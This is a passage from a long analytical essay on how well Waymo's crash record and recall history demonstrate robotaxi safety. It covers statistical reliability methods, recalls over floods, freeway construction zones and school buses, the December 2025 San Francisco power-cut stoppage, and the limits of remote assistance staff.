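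Waymo's published results do not show which fleet it resembles more. Its reduction in injury crashes has barely changed since 7 million miles. That could be because most of the remaining failures are one-offs, or because other drivers cause most of the remaining crashes, which Waymo's engineers cannot fix. A tally of causes, including how many have occurred only once, would be far more informative than another update of the average.

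### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants met the limits of testing long before robotaxis. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for such software is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this, or more than 300,000 years with a single machine. Butler and Finelli argued that running several independently written programs and comparing their outputs does not solve the problem, because showing that the programs fail independently would take a similar amount of testing.

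Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if an assessor's only evidence is that software has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50 percent. The assessor can be 95 percent confident only about a future period roughly a nineteenth as long as the record.

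Matching human drivers is a much easier target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one death per million hours of driving, a thousand times the aviation target. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be about 11 million hours, which is roughly enough evidence for human-level safety. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will only accept machines that are a thousand times safer than people. They estimate that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles, while the rule of three gives about 90 billion. If the public does demand that standard, it will be many years before mileage alone can show that a fleet meets it.

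### Combining mileage with other evidence

Assessors usually know something about a car before it drives on public roads, such as how its makers designed and tested it. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the road record. An assessor starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive. When the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor can easily make the prior too optimistic without noticing.

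Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. Strigini was one of the researchers. Their main example concerns deaths and works as follows:

1. The assessor chooses an engineering goal, here a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.
2. The assessor states how confident they are, before road testing, that the car meets this goal. Call this confidence *θ*.
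3. The assessor also sets a floor, the best rate that any real car could achieve, here one death in 10^15 miles.
4. The method searches every prior that fits these beliefs and picks the one that gives the least confidence in the claim at issue, here that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.
5. The assessor updates that worst-case prior with the road record.

If there have been no deaths, the worst case is easy to describe. Either the car exactly meets its goal, with probability *θ*, or it is just slightly worse than human drivers, which makes it as hard as possible to catch. Each mile without a death then favors the good car a little:

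*odds that the claim is true after n miles = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)*

Here *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is the goal. Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90 percent already has odds of 9 to 1 and needs the road record only to roughly double them. The same formula gives the miles for other starting points:

| Confidence before road testing | Miles without a death for 95 percent confidence |
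| --- | --- |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 10 percent | 476 million |

An assessor who starts with even odds that the car meets the safety goal needs almost as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated. Strong earlier evidence cuts that distance by three-quarters, while weak evidence makes it much longer. Because the assessor has claimed nothing about rates below the goal, no amount of clean driving can justify a claim that the car is safer than the goal requires.

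A single death changes the result considerably. For an assessor who began at 90 percent, the same method requires about 1.6 billion miles with one death, compared with 435 million under the ordinary Poisson calculation. The requirements differ because the assessor set the floor low enough that a good car might be almost perfect, and a death is very strong evidence against an almost perfect car. If the assessor could show that even a good car would do no better than the goal, the requirement would fall to about 500 million miles.

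This makes the choice of which deaths to count very important. Other drivers will sometimes crash fatally into a robotaxi that has done nothing wrong, so no car could come close to one such death in 10^15 miles. An assessor who counts every fatal crash therefore needs a much higher floor and a less ambitious goal. Counting only deaths caused by the car's own errors allows the strict goal to stay, but the assessor then has to decide who was at fault, and those decisions can be biased.

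### Where prior confidence could come from

Justifying 90 percent confidence in the first place is harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar past systems, with similar evidence of safety, that later proved free of dangerous faults. Few driverless fleets have run long enough to help answer that, and Cruise is one of those few. Simple safety monitors without machine learning could also add confidence, but Waymo's own checking layer is not that kind of monitor.

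A simple monitor may not be enough for a car. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a conventional monitor must interpret the street for itself to prevent crashes without constantly braking for harmless things. In falling snow, for example, it must distinguish snowflakes from obstacles. Software that can do this is usually too complex to verify.

Their alternative is to have the main driving system, which may be a learned one, select sensor readings that support its proposed action. A small, verifiable program then checks the evidence. To drive ahead, the system might submit lidar points that cover the path closely enough to rule out any large object there. The sensors sign the readings digitally so that the driving system cannot alter them.

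This design could justify strong prior confidence about certain crashes, because engineers would only have to verify the small program and trust the sensors. But someone must still have anticipated how good readings can mislead. In the hypothetical case of the movers and their mirror, lidar beams could bounce off the glass and make the street look clear, and the checker might approve the evidence.

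### When failure records lack detail

Even a cautious calculation can be too optimistic if the failure data are crude. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who know which error occurred with assessors who know only that the monitor failed.

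Knowing the type of error makes no difference until the monitor makes one. Until then, every assessor needs the same number of correct decisions to reach 95 percent confidence. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first error. An assessor who doesn't know the type of error then needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence. An assessor who does know it, and who assumed from the start that both types were possible, needs about 10 trillion more.

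Without that assumption, confidence in the monitor drops to zero after the error and never recovers, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of error. In the worst case, the error that occurred is of that kind, so the monitor must be bad.

These extreme results come from worst-case priors, and the numbers refer to a monitor's decisions, not miles or deaths. Few engineers would lose all confidence after one error in 900 billion decisions. Still, the practical lesson is that an assessor who leaves out the type of failure is not necessarily being cautious.

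Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that decisions are independent. When an assessor had some doubt about independence, a longer run without errors at first raised the worst-case confidence but eventually lowered it. A very long run without errors can mean that conditions stayed easy, which is little evidence of how the monitor would behave once conditions changed. Their main results also apply only to periods without significant changes to the software or its surroundings.

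Outsiders who study robotaxis have much less detail than this method requires. Federal crash reports describe collisions but not software errors. Without revealing how its models work, Waymo could publish the cause of each serious failure, the software version involved and the number of miles driven on that version. Researchers could then calculate how often new types of failure appear and check whether old ones return after a fix.

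## Recalls and investigations of failures inside the envelope

Waymo's recall notices are the nearest public substitute for such a list of causes. In a recall, a company formally notifies NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect. Waymo owns all its cars, so it applies the remedy itself, either by updating the software or by limiting where the cars drive. Each notice describes the defect, what happened and when, and what Waymo changed. The notices give some evidence on whether the operating envelope keeps cars safe and how the software handles situations its engineers had not prepared it for.

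The school-bus recall of December 2025 was Waymo's fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. At least four more have followed. The two recalls in 2024 came after collisions in Phoenix. In one case, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart as a tow truck pulled it backwards at an angle. In the other, a Waymo car hit a utility pole in an alley.

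The third recall, in May 2025, concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers across the road. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier, after reports of 17 crashes and five possible traffic violations, according to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates since December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was hurt in the 16 collisions. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that its engineers had already found the weakness and were updating the software when the investigation began.

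The finished update reached the whole fleet on December 26, 2024, more than four months before the recall. Waymo said it filed the recall "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". A recall date therefore may not show when the cars had the fault.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed, but drove in. The flood carried it away, and crews recovered it from beside Salado Creek four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert: Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

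In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported a defect that could cause its cars to slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. The sensors and the software that interprets their data had worked correctly, and the error was in the driving decision that followed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system.

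The flooded road was inside the operating envelope. Waymo wrote in its recall notice that it had "modified the approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions with a raised risk of flooding, so the scope must have included those conditions before. Waymo's published envelope for California also allows all rain, though this road was in San Antonio, Texas.

Waymo made that change on the day of the accident, using weather controls and updates to the cars' maps. Its internal Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. This is very fast if the problem began on April 20, when Waymo's chronology starts. But WPXI reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio on April 4. Waymo may have seen that as a separate problem, since the recall covers only higher-speed roads. If not, it had a warning 16 days before it changed anything.

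Restrictions like these also depend on someone predicting where water will collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests that the April restrictions were too narrow. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and it required the company to submit an amended report.

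### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, when one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

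A month later, on May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger whose car drove through freeway works that month with police behind it told CBS News that the car sped up.

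The April measures were unlikely to prevent the May events. Better information about planned closures helps a car that would otherwise miss a sign, but it doesn't stop a car from crossing a line of cones to get away from something else.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. The recall's new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing the software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

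The failures recurred in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a filing in which Waymo reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California's DMV dated the best-known incident, in which three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame, to November 5. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing all traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

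On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents had come after Waymo's corrections in the spring. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway driving in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall on November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

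That makes at least 24 known incursions in seven months. Waymo said that the 11 in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries, and it listed none in its recall notice for the 13 in the spring. The 24 incursions could count as one recurring type of failure or as several (missed ramp signs, crossed cones and the "unusual circumstances" Waymo cites for the autumn events). That choice affects the estimate of how many unseen types remain, but the danger to road workers is much the same.

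### Stopped school buses

The school-bus failures began with a software update, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars had long been programmed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This rule did not cause the failures until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while children were still getting on or off.

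Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On September 22, Waymo's monitoring caught a car passing a bus, which the company later identified as the first event of this kind. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a media report that a car in Atlanta had driven around a bus on September 22 while children were getting off. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and inferred from this that there had probably been similar incidents before.

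By the end of November, the school district in Austin had recorded 19 violations, one of them while a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo had decided on October 30 to correct the software outside its normal release schedule, and the correction reached every affected car between November 5 and 17. The company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

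Austin's schools reported five violations in November and another on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. The November violations could have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the December one could not have. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had already asked Waymo whether it planned a recall and whether it would stop driving in Austin while children travelled to and from school, as the district had requested.

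A violation on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The morning was clear and dry, and the speed limit was 35 mph. The November software change concerned the car's reasoning about blocking the bus, so it did not protect against a wrong answer from a person.

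In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

We can't tell whether the fix reduced the rate of incidents from the fact that most of them happened after it. Suppose NHTSA had found 100 incidents, 40 in the nine weeks from mid-September to November 17 and 60 afterwards. If the 60 were spread over the following year, the weekly number would have fallen by about 73 percent, and the number per mile by more, because the fleet was growing. If they all happened by the start of March, the weekly number would have fallen by only about 10 percent. Waymo's statement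 about citations fits the second pattern better. If that pattern is right, later changes probably did more than the recall to solve the problem.

### A police officer out of sight

Floods, roadworks and school buses are familiar hazards that Waymo's engineers could have listed in advance. The rare-novelty objection concerns unlisted combinations, and a November 2026 recall involved something closer to one. On May 8, one of the police officers directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

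Every part of that scene is common, but the car had to retain an instruction after the person who gave it was out of view, which human drivers do easily. Waymo began installing a fix in mid-September and finished on November 6, almost exactly six months after the collision.

The other recalls suggest a revision to the objection. Unforeseen failures can occur even in situations that everyone foresaw, because two sensible rules can conflict, and an operating envelope does not determine which one takes priority. In the school-bus case, a rule against blocking buses overrode the duty to stay stopped. In the freeway case, avoiding other hazards overrode staying out of a closed lane. Cruise's car was also following a sensible rule when it pulled over after a collision.

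### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), describe five cars queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and quickly crossed the road between it and the car in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked. The girl fell, then got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

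Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child, and estimates, using its peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). Impact energy is proportional to the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

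NHTSA is asking whether 17 mph was too fast. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists the warning signs, including other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and says the agency will examine whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison doesn't address this question because it assumes a human driver would have started at the same speed.

A rough calculation shows why starting speed matters. Under steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount:

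*starting speed² − impact speed² = 2 × deceleration × braking distance*

For the Waymo car, that amount was about 17² − 6², or 253. If the car had started at 15.9 mph, the square root of 253, and begun braking at the same place and just as hard, it would have stopped just before reaching the girl. Driving only slightly more slowly might therefore have prevented the collision. The same calculation for Waymo's model human gives 17² − 14², or 93, so that driver would have needed to start below about 10 mph to stop in time. The car's quick reaction was an advantage, but caution before the girl appeared would also have helped.

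This was a familiar kind of hazard, and the collision is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's published record, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. The collision has little effect on Waymo's average performance.

### How well the corrections worked

Waymo corrected each of the recalled faults only after its cars had met the hazard on public roads. The intervals between the first known event and the completed software fix vary widely:

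| Hazard | First known event | Time to completed software fix | Similar events after the first correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gates and chains | December 2022 | About 25 months | Unknown |
| Stopped school buses | September 2025 | 8 weeks | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified |
| Flooded roads | April 2026 | No final fix in the May filing | Cars apparently entered flooded streets in May |
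| Freeway construction | April 2026 | 11 weeks | 7 in May, then at least 11 in October and November |
| Officers directing traffic | May 2026 | 26 weeks | Too early to tell |

Robotaxi supporters can point out that even the slower corrections have no equivalent among human drivers. Someone who nearly drowns at a flooded crossing may drive more carefully for life, but other drivers learn nothing from it. Waymo put its flood restrictions on 3,791 cars in a day, and its school-bus update reached the whole affected fleet 18 days after the decision to release it. This advantage may help explain why Waymo's crash rate per million miles was still falling, according to a Los Angeles Times analysis reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

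But the same distribution system put the school-bus fault into the fleet within weeks. A correction that is delivered quickly can also fail to fix the problem. The freeway record is the clearest example, because Waymo twice changed its software or procedures in response to construction zones, and its cars twice entered closed lanes again.

Narrowing the operating envelope was more dependable than new software where the hazard was tied to a particular kind of road. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone, even if its software is faulty. The flood restrictions worked less well because they relied on forecasts. Narrowing is hardly practical for officers directing traffic, since they can appear at any intersection. Keeping the cars off the road at certain hours, as Austin requested, would have removed most of the danger around school buses, but the operator would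 have lost its morning and afternoon business.

These cases suggest that the envelope contributes to safety, but mainly because the company or a regulator can narrow it once a fault is known. The original limits allowed the cars onto flood-prone roads and into freeway construction zones before anyone had shown that the software could handle them. A narrower envelope stops providing protection if the company widens it again before understanding the fault.

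### Why so few people were hurt

One explanation for the lack of injuries is that the cars kept avoiding collisions even when they broke a traffic rule. Waymo makes this argument in the school-bus recall, noting that its sensors and pedestrian-detection systems were still fully working as its cars passed the buses. The explanation is plausible, and the Santa Monica car's hard braking shows how quickly those systems can react. But they can't help a car that has driven into deep water, and they failed to prevent the collision with the hidden vehicle on May 8.

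The lack of injuries may also reflect the small number of events. In Austin and Atlanta, 25 recorded passings of school buses caused no injuries. By the rule of three, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of injury per passing is below about 12 percent. The 24 freeway incursions give almost the same limit, assuming that the spring ones injured nobody. A 12 percent chance of injuring a child or a road worker would be unacceptable, so the absence of injuries in so few events is very weak evidence of safety.

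Luck also played a part, since both cars that entered high water in San Antonio were empty. A passenger in the car that reached Salado Creek could have drowned. If Waymo's cars are empty half the time, the chance that both would be empty is one in four.

The published injury rate would have reflected little of this even if the outcomes had been worse. San Antonio isn't one of the five metropolitan areas in Waymo's comparison, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. Crash rates also don't count a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

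If all 24 freeway incursions had ended in injury crashes, Waymo's count would have risen from about 183 to 207, and its reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82 to 80 percent. If all 24 had caused serious injuries, Waymo would have had 27 serious-injury crashes against an expected 58, and its reduction in those crashes would have fallen from 95 to 53 percent. A construction crew on a freeway has little protection from a car at speed, so the serious-injury rate is the better measure here.

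### Errors that nobody counts

Waymo's cars pass roadworks and school buses every day, but none of the recall notices gives the total number of encounters, and the public record doesn't show how many the cars handled correctly. Without these figures, nobody can calculate how often the cars fail.

Human drivers make the same mistakes, and no company has to report them to NHTSA. When the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin on January 12, five other vehicles also passed it illegally, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped. Only the robotaxi's mistake led to a federal investigation. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but Waymo did not include those rates in the filing.

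School buses allow a fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. The bus in Austin had cameras that record every vehicle that fails to stop, with or without a human driver. Waymo's logs should show how often its cars met a stopped bus and waited. With a traffic count for human drivers, the district and the company could work out how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each pass a stopped bus on the same streets.

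## Fleet-wide stoppages and the part played by remote staff

Most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls involved one car, or a few, at a time, but a single event can stop hundreds of robotaxis at once. Waymo's cars share driving software, maps, mobile networks, depots and support staff, so a problem with any of these can affect every car that depends on it. Human drivers have separate judgement, eyesight and habits, so if one freezes at a confusing junction, the next will probably find a way through.

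A common-cause failure can stop a whole fleet even when the software has no fault. Each car can follow a cautious rule that works well for one car but causes trouble when hundreds follow it at once. Most mileage statistics are based on the assumption that cars fail independently, so they are of little use for predicting fleet-wide stoppages.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request confirmation from remote staff that it can go. Waymo introduced this check early in its deployment, out of caution, and says it worked in smaller power cuts.

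Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission describe what happened. One is from Waymo (2026). The city's transport agency wrote the other, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), together with the police, fire and emergency management departments. They give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
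| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Fire crews set out for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
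| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stuck cars to the city reach their peak |

At first Waymo would not say how many cars had stopped. Its lawyer cited trade secrets at a hearing on January 9, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company disclosed that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 long stops. The state counts a stop if a car cannot proceed without outside help for at least two minutes.

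The 1,593 long stops average about two per car, and after more than 96 percent of them the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, though some of those cars were parked out of the way. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

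### Why the requests piled up

Waymo's remote staff work as a pool, with each agent taking the next request from any car. A pool works well as long as cars need help at unrelated moments. Suppose 40 cars need an agent at a typical moment. If their needs are independent, the number would rarely exceed 60, and 70 agents would be plenty.

A power cut makes many cars request help at once. If the 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, they can answer 140 a minute. If 200 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a car that requests help must wait more than four minutes. These numbers are invented, but with any pool of staff, waiting times grow like this once requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them.

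Waiting cars can then make the congestion worse. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move one car before they could free the next. He thought this would be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests rather than to lost connections. But a larger emergency could easily cause both, because phone masts need electricity too.

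Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers received about 40 percent more emergency calls than average that day. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed the hotline too, so the main way to get the stranded cars moved became slower when it was needed.

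The hotline had also failed in earlier emergencies. On June 8, 2025, for example, dispatchers called five times and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This should help it act sooner than it did in December, when it took almost an hour to suspend the service. It can also mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there request confirmation less often. It told the supervisors that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

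The changes to the cars are specific to power cuts. An earthquake would create different problems, such as determining whether a cracked road is passable, and marking a blackout would not solve those. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a failure like this, regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and exercises to test them.

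Fewer confirmation requests also mean that the cars more often cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without checking with a remote agent. This is probably sensible if agents nearly always told them to go, but if agents often told them to wait, the old check was preventing some dangerous crossings. Waymo has not published how often agents told cars to wait.

### Harm without a crash

Waymo's crash rate does not include the ambulance's 40-minute delay. If another driver had hit the stationary Waymo car, that collision would have counted, even if it caused only a slight injury. The city's filing does not say what happened to the patient, but even a death caused by the delay would not have appeared in Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

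The city found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one car. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes many incidents went unrecorded because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also accepts that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

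A single car can cause the same kind of harm without a fleet-wide stoppage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car got in the way of an ambulance responding to a shooting in Austin. A police officer took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system, then drove the car into a garage. The ambulance took another route, and police said the incident had no serious consequences.

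Delays like these are unlikely to cause more harm than Waymo's cars seem to prevent in normal traffic, given three known obstructions of emergency crews in one day and 841 fewer injury crashes. But the harm could rise steeply in a disaster, when more cars would be stuck and more people would be waiting for help. The city warned about larger fleets in larger emergencies, and the crash record provides almost no evidence about those.

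A better measure already exists but is mostly secret. Companies report long stops to the state every quarter, and Waymo claims confidentiality for that data. It also argues that the official definition includes routine stops, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. That objection is reasonable, but Waymo could address it by publishing the cause, place and duration of each stop.

### What remote staff do

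Remote assistance is different from remote driving. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents answer questions from the cars rather than watching over particular cars. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others require an agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its remote staff answer a car's question within seconds on average, and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its questions before the answer arrives. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. At the time of the letter, nobody had used it outside training.

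About 70 agents were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. Half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The most experienced agents, who deal with collisions and the police, all work in the United States.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often their cars send requests for help to remote staff, and all seven refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo says only that its requests per mile have fallen substantially.

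The staffing figures limit how much help remote agents could give. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, or at most 10.6 seconds per mile over four million miles. At an average of 25 mph, a mile takes 144 seconds, so agents could attend to the cars for at most about 7 percent of their driving time. This supports Waymo's claim that its staff are not secretly driving the cars. But if each request for help takes 30 seconds to answer, the same staff could answer one about every three miles, so the figures don't establish whether help is rare or routine.

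Other companies divide the work differently. Tesla's remote staff can take direct control of a car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Limiting the number of cars is a sensible way to avoid overloading staff, but it doesn't help cars already stuck in a junction.

Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* reports that Tesla has cited the San Francisco power cut as evidence that its own model is more reliable. That model includes human drivers in the cars, and a driver could have driven through a junction with its traffic lights out without waiting for an answer from remote staff.

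### The audit and the limits of rejecting advice

In November 2025, a month before the power cut, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one facility, examined training, daily operations and cybersecurity, and checked that agents were assisting the cars, not driving them remotely. They confirmed that Waymo followed an industry best-practice document. Waymo did not report any test of how the service would cope if hundreds of cars requested help at once, or any measurement of how often agents answer correctly.

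Wrong answers from remote agents matter because the car cannot always detect them. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. But when the car sends an agent a question it cannot resolve itself, it has much less to check the answer against, as with the school bus in Austin in January 2026, when the car accepted an agent's wrong answer.

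This case, which Markey's office cites, is a good reason to doubt that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The office's concern about transmission delays is less convincing. They average 150 milliseconds each way for Waymo's American centres and 250 for its overseas ones, and the extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a stationary car waiting for advice. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, and the harmful delays in San Francisco lasted minutes.

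### Separating the software from the service

Waymo's crash record reflects the whole service, including the cars, the operating envelope, the remote staff and the rules for suspending trips, and not just the learned driving system. The record also contains few miles from the worst hours of an emergency, because the service stops when conditions become bad enough, as it did at 5:55 p.m. that Saturday.

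Waymo replies that assistance is part of the design. It calls the requests a "helpful safety redundancy" and says its cars send them even when they could confidently proceed. This is a good reply for passengers and cyclists, who care whether the whole service is safe. It is less helpful for judging learned systems from the record, because another system might have equally good software but no staff to consult.

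Remote staff probably contribute little directly to the low crash rate. An answer that takes several seconds cannot help a car brake for a child, and Waymo says its cars' requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. Staff could still prevent crashes indirectly, by keeping a car from entering a situation its software has interpreted incorrectly, but how much this contributes is unknown.

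The power cut also weakens one reply to the rare-novelty objection, which is that a car doesn't need to interpret every strange situation if it can detect its own uncertainty, stop and request help from remote staff. That works when cars meet strange situations one at a time, but when hundreds meet the same one together, there may be no staff free to respond, and stopping becomes a hazard.

Waymo logs every interaction between its remote agents and its cars, and those logs could go far in helping it separate the agents' contribution to safety from the software's. It could publish the number of requests for help per million miles and the share of answers that changed what the car did. For each answer that did, it could replay the scene in simulation without the answer and see whether the car would have crashed, broken a traffic rule or only waited longer.

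Agents could also answer a random sample of the questions that cars had already resolved, without seeing what the car decided. Where they disagreed, investigators could determine whether the agent or the car was right. If the cars were nearly always right, the record would be better evidence about the software, at least for the kinds of question that cars resolve alone.

Crash reports could state whether a car had received advice from remote staff in the minute before impact. Zoox says its federal reports would already mention any part that remote staff played. A company could learn how its fleet behaves when remote staff are overwhelmed by holding a drill on closed roads, with many cars, a simulated blackout and far too few staff.

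## Whether the record carries over to new software, cities and roads

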